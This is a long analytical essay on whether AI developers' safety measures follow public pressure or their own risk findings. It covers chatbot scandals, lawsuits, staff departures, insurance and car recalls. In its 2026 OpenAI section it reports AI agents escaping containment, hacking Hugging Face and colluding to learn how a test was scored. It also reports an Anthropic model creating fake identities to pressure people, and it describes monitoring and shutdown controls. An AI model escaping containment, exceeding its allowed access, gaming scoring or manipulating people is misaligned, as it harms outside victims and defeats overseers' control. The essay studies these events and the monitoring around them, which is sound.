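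An internal document obtained by Reuters shows that Meta knew its rules permitted its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, which set out in more than 200 pages what the chatbots were allowed to say. Meta deleted the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them but before the article appeared, so an event study that used the publication date would place this response before its cause. Two weeks after publication, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. In January 2026, shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

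xAI had a warning from outside. The Midas Project told Reuters that it had warned in August 2025 that people could use the company's image generator to undress others. In late December users of X began doing so on a large scale, and some of the pictures showed children. xAI first restricted the tool on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator opened an investigation. Five days after the first restriction, xAI extended its limits to everyone. Reuters reporters who tested Grok again after the change still obtained sexualised images in most of their first attempts.

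In each case the company took its first step within a week of publicity, and that step concerned the same subject as the complaint, as Cyert and March's theory implies. The more costly steps usually followed a second source of pressure, such as a hearing, an approaching trial or a national ban. Each event's contribution is hard to estimate because no developer can serve as a reliable control. The pressure on OpenAI had spread to its competitors by September 11, 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission demanded information about chatbots and children from seven companies, including all four in the table.

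### Suits by state attorneys general

Garcia and several other families agreed in January 2026 to settle their claims against Character.AI and Google for money. Such settlements don't end cases brought by state attorneys general, who can also ask a court to order changes to a product. Kentucky sued Character.AI that same month. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026).

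The eight states alleged that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They said the chatbot had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

OpenAI introduced its parental controls more than a year before the October suits, so the suits cannot have prompted the controls. The controls also did not end the legal pressure, partly because a developer can still be liable for harm that happened before it improved its product. California's November suit concerned a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, rather than harm to ChatGPT's users.

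After Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, attorneys general also objected to the company selling its users' conversations, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In December Character.AI announced a buyer and said the sale would exclude minors' accounts and data. Other users' data would still go to the buyer, so the sale only partly met the states' objection.

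### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Lawsuits mostly reveal harm that has already happened, while safety staff can reveal how a developer views future harm, or that it has failed to act on that view. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known example.

OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI pledged the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, to be provided over four years. The team's share of the total would therefore shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. If total capacity grew fourfold, for example, the original 20% would become 5%.

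Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Lawfare recounts. The public thus learned that OpenAI was giving the team less than its leader thought the danger required. Aaronson, who was on the team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that OpenAI was splitting it up and merging it into other teams. Some of the research could therefore continue, but without leaders who could demand computing power for it.

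The evidence does not establish Lawfare's conclusion that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Leike's account also fits a company whose leaders still believed in the danger but gave scarce chips to products that brought in money. In the model, a rise in c, the cost of effort, would produce the same result as a fall in r, the estimated risk.

OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee on May 28, eleven days after Leike's criticism. Altman was a member, and the committee had 90 days to review the company's safety practices. In September 2024 Altman left, and it became an independent board committee with the power to delay a release. The committee lasted because the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal power over OpenAI, insisted on it long after most of the press had stopped covering it. A year after Altman left, they made its authority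 over safety a condition of letting OpenAI restructure as a more conventional company.

OpenAI responded to the scandal by creating a visible new committee but did not publicly renew its less visible computing pledge, as the pressure explanation predicts. The departures also continued. Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left, and reported former employee Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that the number of people working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, resigned that October. The company disbanded the readiness team at the same time, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

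### Staff who take their concerns outside

An employee's warning helps compare the two explanations because the employer may hear it privately long before the public does. In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator produced violent and sexual pictures. He reported this internally and asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool, but it did not. On March 6, 2024, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, and CNBC reported the story. Within two days Microsoft was blocking some of the prompts he had identified. Microsoft had known about his findings for about three months, so publicity explains the timing much better than new information does. But Jones had no role in Microsoft's safety testing, and the company may have thought his concerns exaggerated until others shared them.

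In 2024, former OpenAI employees who criticised the company risked losing vested shares under their departure agreements. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said these shares could be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news website Vox reported on them. Because employees had a strong reason to keep quiet, they may have been more worried than the public record shows. California's SB 53 has since given legal protection to some employees who report catastrophic risks.

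A resignation may also carry very little information. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler left OpenAI and called the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble". *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) covers departures from OpenAI and Anthropic within one week in February 2026. Such statements show that some well-informed people were worried, but without a test result or an account of a rejected proposal, they do not show whether the developer's own estimate of the risk had changed.

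David Robinson's departure from OpenAI in October 2026 revealed more about how the company worked. He had spent three and a half years there and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) adds that he led the drafting of OpenAI's current frontier safety framework, so he was criticising a system he had helped to build.

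In an essay for *The Atlantic* on October 3, Robinson argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and should work with the care of nuclear plants. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he described OpenAI as having "thrived by trial and error", a method whose failures become more serious as the systems grow more capable. He thought the main problem was the company's culture and its constant rush towards the next launch, rather than any missing rule. If he is right, a frontier safety framework can be sound on paper and still fail because the people applying it have too little time.

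OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. Some readers questioned Robinson's motives, and 爱范儿 quotes one who wanted departing employees to disclose how much company stock they had held and sold. Such disclosure could help readers judge a critic's interests, though wealth also allows some people to speak freely.

The essay's effect on OpenAI is hard to measure. Robinson cited an incident in which OpenAI's systems had escaped control during testing, and the company was already changing its practices in response to that summer's events. A safety measure announced in late October could have resulted from the incident, the essay or work begun in August.

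In the same week, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called improper handling of sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal had described them as alignment and safety researchers. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, accepted that such researchers should not be free to reveal technical secrets but said OpenAI needed to explain what kind of information was involved. Without that explanation, remaining employees may not know which disclosures could get them fired, and that uncertainty could discourage even legitimate warnings.

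Employees can also influence a developer without leaving. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), drawing on Axios, describes researchers pressing executives for stronger safety measures and more government oversight. Competition for the best-known researchers had raised some pay packages to hundreds of millions of dollars, so executives have reason to take a threat to resign seriously. This internal pressure works much like a customer's threat to leave, and it can force a developer to act on its safety staff's risk estimate even when its executives think the danger is smaller.

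### What companies do after incidents

Case studies can't show how organisations usually respond. Popchanovska and colleagues, whose study first appeared in March 2026, looked at 9,705 records from three public databases of AI incidents. Each record was one news article. An AI model listed the responses the article mentioned, then gave the record up to five labels from a set of 32.

The labels fall into eight categories. Four come from an earlier classification: governance, technical and security controls, operational processes, and transparency. The researchers added the other four, which are restrictions on a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial. They classified 6,893 records. The table shows the lowest and highest shares among the three databases, and a record can appear in several rows.

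| Reported response | Share of classified records |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of a system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Training and support, including safety hiring | 10.8–16.5% |
| Payments and market restrictions | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial | 3.3–4.4% |

In the study's totals, reported changes to governance or engineering were more common than payments and denials combined. Subtracting the other categories leaves about 3,560 of the 23,994 labels, or 15%, for governance and technical controls together. Denial accounted for 288 labels, or 1.2%. Payments and market restrictions accounted for at most about 2,180, even if every record in that category had both of its possible labels.

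This does not mean most companies reformed. The articles also cover airlines, law firms and other organisations, and some responses came from courts or regulators. A promise to improve counts the same as an improvement. The record for Raine's death, for example, lists only plans to strengthen protections, because its article appeared before OpenAI carried them out. Popchanovska and colleagues expect the figure for denial to be too low, since a company's silence is rarely reported. The figure for engineering is probably too low as well, because companies make many technical changes without telling journalists.

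The labels involve a good deal of judgement. Two people who independently labelled 300 records agreed on about two-thirds of the labels either of them used. The AI model agreed with each of them somewhat more often, but it made mistakes. In one record about ChatGPT falsely calling a Norwegian man a murderer, for example, it applied the label for restricting a system to Apple's suspension of an unrelated news tool.

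One case in the study began in 2023, when a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. The Italian data protection authority restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done. In response, OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the problems and restored the service that spring. It said throughout that it believed it was complying with the law. A company may therefore change its product even while it disputes its liability.

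### Scandals that brought little change

The four product cases might give a false impression because people remember a scandal better when a company changed something afterwards. A fair test would start with a list of scandals and then look for responses. The incident databases come closer to this. The AI model found no response to an incident in 2,803 of the 9,705 records (29%).

That share is 5% in the AI Incident Database, 18% in the AIAAIC repository and 35% in the OECD's monitor. Some articles raise the share because they did not describe an actual incident or appeared before the company had time to respond. The true rate of inaction could be well below 29%, or above it if many announced measures never took effect.

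Earlier scandals at the same companies are more revealing. In August 2025 The Verge reported that xAI's new video tool had produced nude images of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. xAI kept the tool's "spicy" setting, and five months later its products caused a much larger scandal of the same kind. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with users who said they were children. Meta restricted some sexual role-play for accounts registered to minors, but its written rules still allowed romantic talk with children until Reuters asked about them more than three months later.

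Another of Meta's chatbots invited a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man to meet it at an address in New York. He fell on his way there in March 2025 and died. Four months later, before publishing its story, Reuters found the same character still flirting with users. Meta may not have known about the death during those months, so the case supports the claim that harm changes little without publicity more than the claim that Meta ignored a warning.

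These failures suggest that publicity is more likely to get a strong response when the evidence is hard to dismiss, there are many identifiable victims, and a simple product change is available. Reuters had Meta's own document, which the company could not dismiss as a reporter's unusual test. The Grok scandal of January 2026 had many identifiable victims and led governments to block the service, whereas the one in August mostly concerned a celebrity and an optional setting. Meta and Grok's developer could also each turn off a particular feature. Leike's complaint about computing power involved no injured person, and no simple product change would have satisfied the public. With so few cases this explanation is a guess, but if it is right, publicity does least about the dangers that most worry safety researchers, which have not yet hurt anyone.

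### Could insurance make the effort steadier?

Liability insurance could turn the occasional cost of a lawsuit into a premium that a developer pays every year, even without a scandal. An insurer could charge less if the developer took more care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists other ways for an insurer to influence its customers: it can inspect their practices, refuse cover to careless firms, leave part of each loss with the customer, and pay for safety research that benefits all of them.

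Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. In the starting case of the first section, the developer's own loss is 20 and its expected penalty is 80, and it chooses 2.3 units of effort. If an insurer covers the whole penalty for a fixed premium, the developer has only its own loss of 20 to reduce, and its effort falls to ln 2, or 0.7 units.

A premium based on the actual risk avoids this. Suppose the initial chance of harm is 10% but an overconfident developer puts it at 5%. Without insurance, the developer chooses 1.6 units of effort (ln 5). If an insurer knows the true risk, can observe the developer's effort and charges the expected cost of the penalty, effort rises to 2.2 units (ln 9). The developer still underestimates its own loss, but the larger part of the cost now depends on the insurer's estimate. Insurance could therefore add a second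 risk estimate to the decision, from a company that loses money if that estimate is too low.

But the article also cites cases in which insurers set premiums too low to win customers, failed to check what customers did, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information. It finds that insurance has the least scope to improve safety when accidents harm a product's own users, since customers can already punish the seller. That would include most of the chatbot cases above. Insurance is more promising for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where market pressure is weak and companies are prone to overconfidence. The article recommends a compulsory scheme for AI, limited to catastrophic risks and preferably run by a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement simply by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Cristian Trout, who wrote the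 article, works for an AI insurance company, but the company did not fund the research.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why compulsory insurance might matter for smaller companies. The company was once valued at a billion dollars (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, October 2026), but the winning bid for its platform in December was just over $32 million. In Shavell's model, a company with so little to lose has too little reason to prevent a harm that would cost its victims hundreds of millions.

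Insurers have so far been cautious. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although another source gave it a much lower figure. The next month it reported that several large insurers were asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers normally estimate risk from past claims, but there are none for an AI catastrophe. They would have to rely on the developers' own tests or on outside evaluators with access to the same systems. A premium could therefore correct a developer's risk estimate only if the insurer had better evidence than the developer chose to show it.

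## OpenAI in 2026: an incident and a risk finding within weeks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Less than three weeks after OpenAI noticed the break-in, its tests of an unreleased model, Astra, suggested that the model might be able to carry out major cyberattacks without human help. Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI therefore faced outside pressure over the break-in and, separately, had a higher internal estimate of risk. Either could explain why it halted some of its training in the following weeks.

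| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's step | Outside events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Jul 19–21 | Halts its hacking tests | Break-in becomes public on Jul 21 |
| End of July | Reorganises its Preparedness team | Experts say OpenAI may have crossed its own limits |
| Aug 7 | Reports that Astra may be "Critical" and pauses some work on it | Incidents at Meta and Anthropic; plans for an "AI Kill Switch" bill |
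| Aug 18 | Announces a two-week halt to some training, and wider monitoring | Press reports that the Preparedness team has gone |
| Sep 1 | Confirms Astra's rating | Press criticism over an undisclosed incident |
| Sep 20–Oct 1 | Pauses training and testing of its most capable models | Senate investigation; breach of an Australian government website |
| Sep 28 | Publishes guidelines for safety cases | White House Accord signed the next day |
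| Nov 18 | Publishes an account of its safeguards | California sues on Nov 16 |

### The break-in

OpenAI had restricted one of its models before the public heard of any break-in. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published on July 20, describes a model built to work on a single task for a long time. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to it and used the failures to design new tests. Outsiders did not know about these failures, so the company's own judgement explains the pause much better than outside pressure does. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing and for describing the problem in detail, but worried that it was putting controls on a model that would still get around its instructions when it could.

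The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see everything they could do. Nobody had told them to target the company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

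OpenAI began treating a fault in its research systems as a security incident on July 5 but did not halt the hacking tests until July 19, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The delay counts slightly against the risk explanation, though staff may not have realised at first that the agents had caused the fault.

After the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of executing code, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. OpenAI was reacting to the incident, but not necessarily to publicity about it. The break-in had shown the company that its containment did not work, which would have worried it even if the news had never come out. The victim was another company, so OpenAI also had little hope of keeping the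 break-in private.

The public debate soon turned to OpenAI's frontier safety framework, which requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. On July 25 Fortune (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own limits. The experts were using a voluntary promise to pressure the company, two weeks before it said anything about Astra.

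### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the report as saying that senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

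OpenAI replied on August 18 that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The two accounts largely agree about who now does the work, but differ over whether people spread across several teams still amount to a Preparedness team.

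Neither explanation predicts this change. We would expect a company responding to pressure to create a visible safety team after a scandal, as OpenAI did with its safety committee in 2024, and a company alarmed by its own tests to strengthen the team that ran them. The reorganisation may have put specialists closer to the models they assess while leaving no single team that sees all the risks together. Without figures for staff or computing power before and after July, the reorganisation is not evidence that OpenAI's safety effort fell.

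### Astra and the first pause

On the evening of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI said the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security standards. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights and began monitoring all its work as an agent.

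The risk explanation predicts these steps well. They came within a day of the finding, concerned the same danger and applied most strictly to the model that had produced the worrying results. No federal rule required them, since the Trump administration was still deciding how to review models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

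OpenAI also faced outside pressure that week. An August 10 article on US Representative Lieu's website (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) described growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Meta had just disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. These events gave OpenAI a reason to publicise its caution, but legislators could not have been reacting to Astra's scores, because OpenAI had only just obtained them.

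The training halt is harder to explain. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for success. The company was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It cited the break-in, the Astra finding and rapid progress in its own research as reasons. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune described the pause as OpenAI's first in AI development over safety concerns.

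The dates make it more likely that the break-in prompted the two-week pause than that the finding about Astra did. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense on August 18. If it was over by then, it had begun by August 4, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. In that case, the finding could not have started the pause, though it could have lengthened the hold on the largest run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, also places the pause after the Hugging Face incident and says it was meant to strengthen the systems used for training. This shows that OpenAI did not need an internal test result to start the halt, but not that it acted because of critics, since the incident had also exposed weak containment.

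### Monitoring that costs 20%

OpenAI announced new monitoring along with the halt. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. These examine what the model did and why, and are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of an important security limit, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

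This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If a training job needs 1,000 chips to run the model and another 500 to update it, monitoring would take about 200 more, which adds 13% to the computing needed for the whole job. The 20% can't be compared with Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its research computing, because OpenAI's figure leaves out all the work it does not monitor. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the extra computing.

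The rules for what to monitor separate OpenAI's responses to the break-in and to the risk finding better than the total cost does. OpenAI had previously concentrated on internal use of its frontier models and on its largest training runs, leaving some other training and testing unmonitored. After the break-in, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest released model. Once it suspected that Astra was Critical, it added every other use of Astra with tools. The first change therefore fits the weakness that the break-in exposed, and the second fits the test result.

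OpenAI was also rewriting its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company presented the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards as models became more capable. OpenAI later applied the existing threshold to Astra rather than using the rewrite to escape it.

### The confirmed rating

On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model rated Critical. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) later supported the rating. The released version took over the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed attempt, though its safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup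 error gave the model some extra access.

OpenAI continued development despite the rating. It had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28, four days before the announcement, because it judged the new safeguards good enough. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of cyber tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had also built a test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

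These figures suggest that training improved the behaviour, but OpenAI designed the tests and decided what result was sufficient. A risk estimate can both start and end a delay, so the developer's judgement matters at both points.

Publicity played a larger part in how OpenAI disclosed incidents. In early September, TechRadar accused the company of hiding for weeks that one of its agents had hijacked a German wiki forum. On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). A week later, it disclosed six more incidents and promised to report simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. The earliest of the six had happened the previous October, according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

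If OpenAI had known about that incident since October, it waited 11 months and disclosed it only after criticism over another case. OpenAI may instead have found the older incidents when it began looking harder after July. The new deadlines were voluntary, and OpenAI said it hoped they would inform shared standards and regulation.

### The second pause

The new monitoring was soon tested. On September 20, an agent in a training exercise that was supposed to be offline reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert on time, within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and two and a half more hours passed before someone ended the run by hand (Thubron, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*). That was about two hours later than the August rules seem to require.

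OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models until October 1. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, and planned a new run with more work on alignment. The company explained that it had relied on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, which had proved false, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

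Outside pressure was also unusually strong. Thubron mentioned a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The week before, Australia had revealed that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a government health statistics site in June, and that OpenAI did not tell the authorities until September. The research organisation Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website, though the department found no evidence that they had affected it. But some of the pressure discouraged caution. Altman's support for a call by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow development had helped provoke an antitrust lawsuit.

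OpenAI's own monitoring found the escape on September 20. Stopping that run was a response to new information about the model and its containment. The reason for the wider pause is less clear. In a statement quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "subsequently decided" on the pause. It may have decided after several days of bad headlines.

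The harm on September 20 was slight compared with the break-in at Hugging Face, but the pause covered more kinds of work. A company that responded only to the damage done would have reacted less strongly the second time. Another escape after two months of repairs gave OpenAI reason to trust its containment less, and it also weakened the company's defence before the Senate. Either OpenAI's own estimate of the risk or outside pressure could therefore explain the size of the response.

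### Safety cases and the November account

During the pause, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI behaves in new and unpredictable ways at each level of ability, which makes it hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft.

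The guidelines came out on September 28, the day before AI companies signed the White House Accord, which fits the explanation that OpenAI was responding to outside pressure. Their content came more directly from the escape eight days earlier, which had disproved an assumption in the argument OpenAI was already using. Writing down such assumptions makes it easier for staff to see when a failure should stop the work.

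OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways to escape from isolated computers, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly separate tasks. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that it had resumed frontier training with internet access barred. Outsiders had demanded better security in general, but these tests went into technical detail that hearings were unlikely to cover.

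OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, employee use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. A model must pass a safety review before each later stage. OpenAI has also fixed the specific failure of September 20. A central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the program running the model has no stop function of its own.

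California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack two days before the company published the account. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) that the state considered the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit came too late to prompt OpenAI's own safeguards, since the company had tightened containment by October and could not have built the control system in two days, but it may have influenced when OpenAI published the account and how much detail it gave. OpenAI could also have expected such a suit since July, in which case the threat of liability may have contributed to the safeguards.

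### Why Anthropic did not pause

Anthropic also had serious incidents. Its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, and the UK AI Security Institute found that its Mythos model had created fake identities to pressure people into accepting malicious code. Yet Anthropic said in August that it saw no need to pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company argued that its existing safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause.

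| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Agents broke into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own research systems | Agents hacked three organisations |
| Risk finding in August | Astra might have Critical cyber abilities | Acceleration of AI research was below the policy's threshold |
| Rule on pausing | Halt development at Critical until safeguards are specified | Had dropped its pause commitment in February |
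| View of its safeguards | Monitoring had not covered all training and testing | Existing safeguards were sufficient |

An event study using Anthropic as the comparison cannot establish why OpenAI paused. Both companies had an incident and faced worried legislators, but only OpenAI had just found that a model might be Critical, and only OpenAI paused. This seems to favour the risk explanation, but the companies also differed in the kind of incident, their rules and their confidence in their safeguards. Any one of the four differences in the table, or any combination of them, could explain why only OpenAI paused. Two companies are too few to distinguish between these 15 possible explanations.

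OpenAI's break-in also affected Anthropic, because it increased scrutiny of the whole industry. Anthropic may have responded by strengthening its monitoring without stopping any training. Both companies slowed some releases or gave selected partners access first, and both joined a public letter on pacing frontier development. Anthropic's decision not to pause therefore doesn't show that its safety effort stayed the same. Outsiders also couldn't easily check its claim that its safeguards were already good enough.

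Evidence from developers that had only an incident or only a risk finding would help separate the two causes. Meta may be one, since it disclosed an incident in early August involving a model still in development. If Meta had no alarming capability result then and still halted training, the incident or the attention it drew would be a likelier cause of the halt.

### Chips, shares and publicity

A shortage of computing power may have made the August halt convenient, but it explains little about which work OpenAI stopped. A company that needs chips to serve customers can stop a training run and call it caution. But the new monitoring required extra computing, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first, rather than the work most likely to bring in money. It also restarted its largest run within ten days of announcing that the run was on hold.

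Preparation for a share sale fits the Preparedness dispute better. Constantin reported that OpenAI described the reorganisation as streamlining before its planned listing. The listing could also have encouraged the pauses, because investors might have feared another break-in more than a few weeks' delay. That would have been outside pressure. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and did not pause, so a planned listing alone does not explain OpenAI's decision.

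Publicity could plausibly explain how OpenAI announced Astra's possible rating. Calling a model too dangerous for ordinary handling also advertises its power, and OpenAI gave Axios the news first, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). But the British test results show that the claim about Astra's abilities had substance. Publicity is also a poor explanation for the second pause, because OpenAI had to report that its containment had failed again and that its automatic shutdown had not worked.

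## Car makers: recalls and crash tests

OpenAI's two pauses are too few to show how companies usually weigh their own tests against outside pressure. Car makers provide many more cases. The US government's recall database goes back to 1966, so researchers can compare thousands of decisions with the complaints, injuries and investigations before and after them.

### How a recall starts

In a safety recall, a car maker offers to fix a dangerous fault without charge. Makers conduct recalls when they determine that a product has a safety defect or breaks a federal standard, according to a report to Congress by the American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The maker then files a report with NHTSA and has 60 days to notify owners, according to the agency's *2024 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2025). Because the process usually starts with the maker's own conclusion,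 a maker that fears an expensive recall has a reason to delay that conclusion by continuing to study the problem.

A car maker often learns of a defect before the regulator, NHTSA, does. The maker receives warranty claims, and an unusually large number of claims for one part is a good sign of a defect, as *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020) points out. NHTSA receives complaints directly from drivers. After a scandal over Firestone tyres in 2000, Congress also required makers to send it data on deaths, injuries, property damage, warranty claims and complaints. But around 2010 NHTSA's investigations office had only 57 employees to study all this, and it received about 35,000 complaints a year, more than 600 for each employee.

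NHTSA doesn't require a fixed number of complaints to open an investigation, according to *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*. Staff screen the complaints and review petitions, then decide which defects to investigate. They conduct a preliminary investigation before a more thorough engineering analysis. If NHTSA concludes that a defect exists and the maker refuses to act, NHTSA can order a recall, which the maker can challenge in court.

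Car makers usually recall cars before they are ordered to. Between 2008 and 2016, 14 large car companies started 556 recalls themselves, and NHTSA, the US regulator, started 80. Recalls started by companies are usually called "voluntary", but the term is misleading. Edmunds' *How NHTSA Gets Cars Recalled* notes that many of them follow NHTSA's decision to investigate.

Even the announcement of an investigation can hurt a car maker. The American regulator, NHTSA, announces investigations when they begin, whereas the British regulator tells consumers only if it concludes that there is a defect. Cho and colleagues compared the two policies using a mathematical model in which a maker receives private but unreliable evidence of a defect and decides whether to report it. Under either policy, the maker has reason to hide a defect that probably exists but would do only moderate harm. Under the American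 policy, it also has reason to hide a suspected defect that might do great harm but may well not exist, because reporting it would drive away customers immediately, even if the suspicion proved wrong.

Publicity can therefore discourage a company from sharing an early estimate of risk, much as Karnofsky thought Anthropic's promise to pause encouraged it to declare its models safe. Cho and colleagues suggested confidential investigations for defects that could do great harm. Their evidence that publicity affects real car makers this way is weak. They observed that most recent high-profile cover-ups came to light in the United States rather than Britain, but the American car market is also far larger.

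### Why makers start recalls themselves

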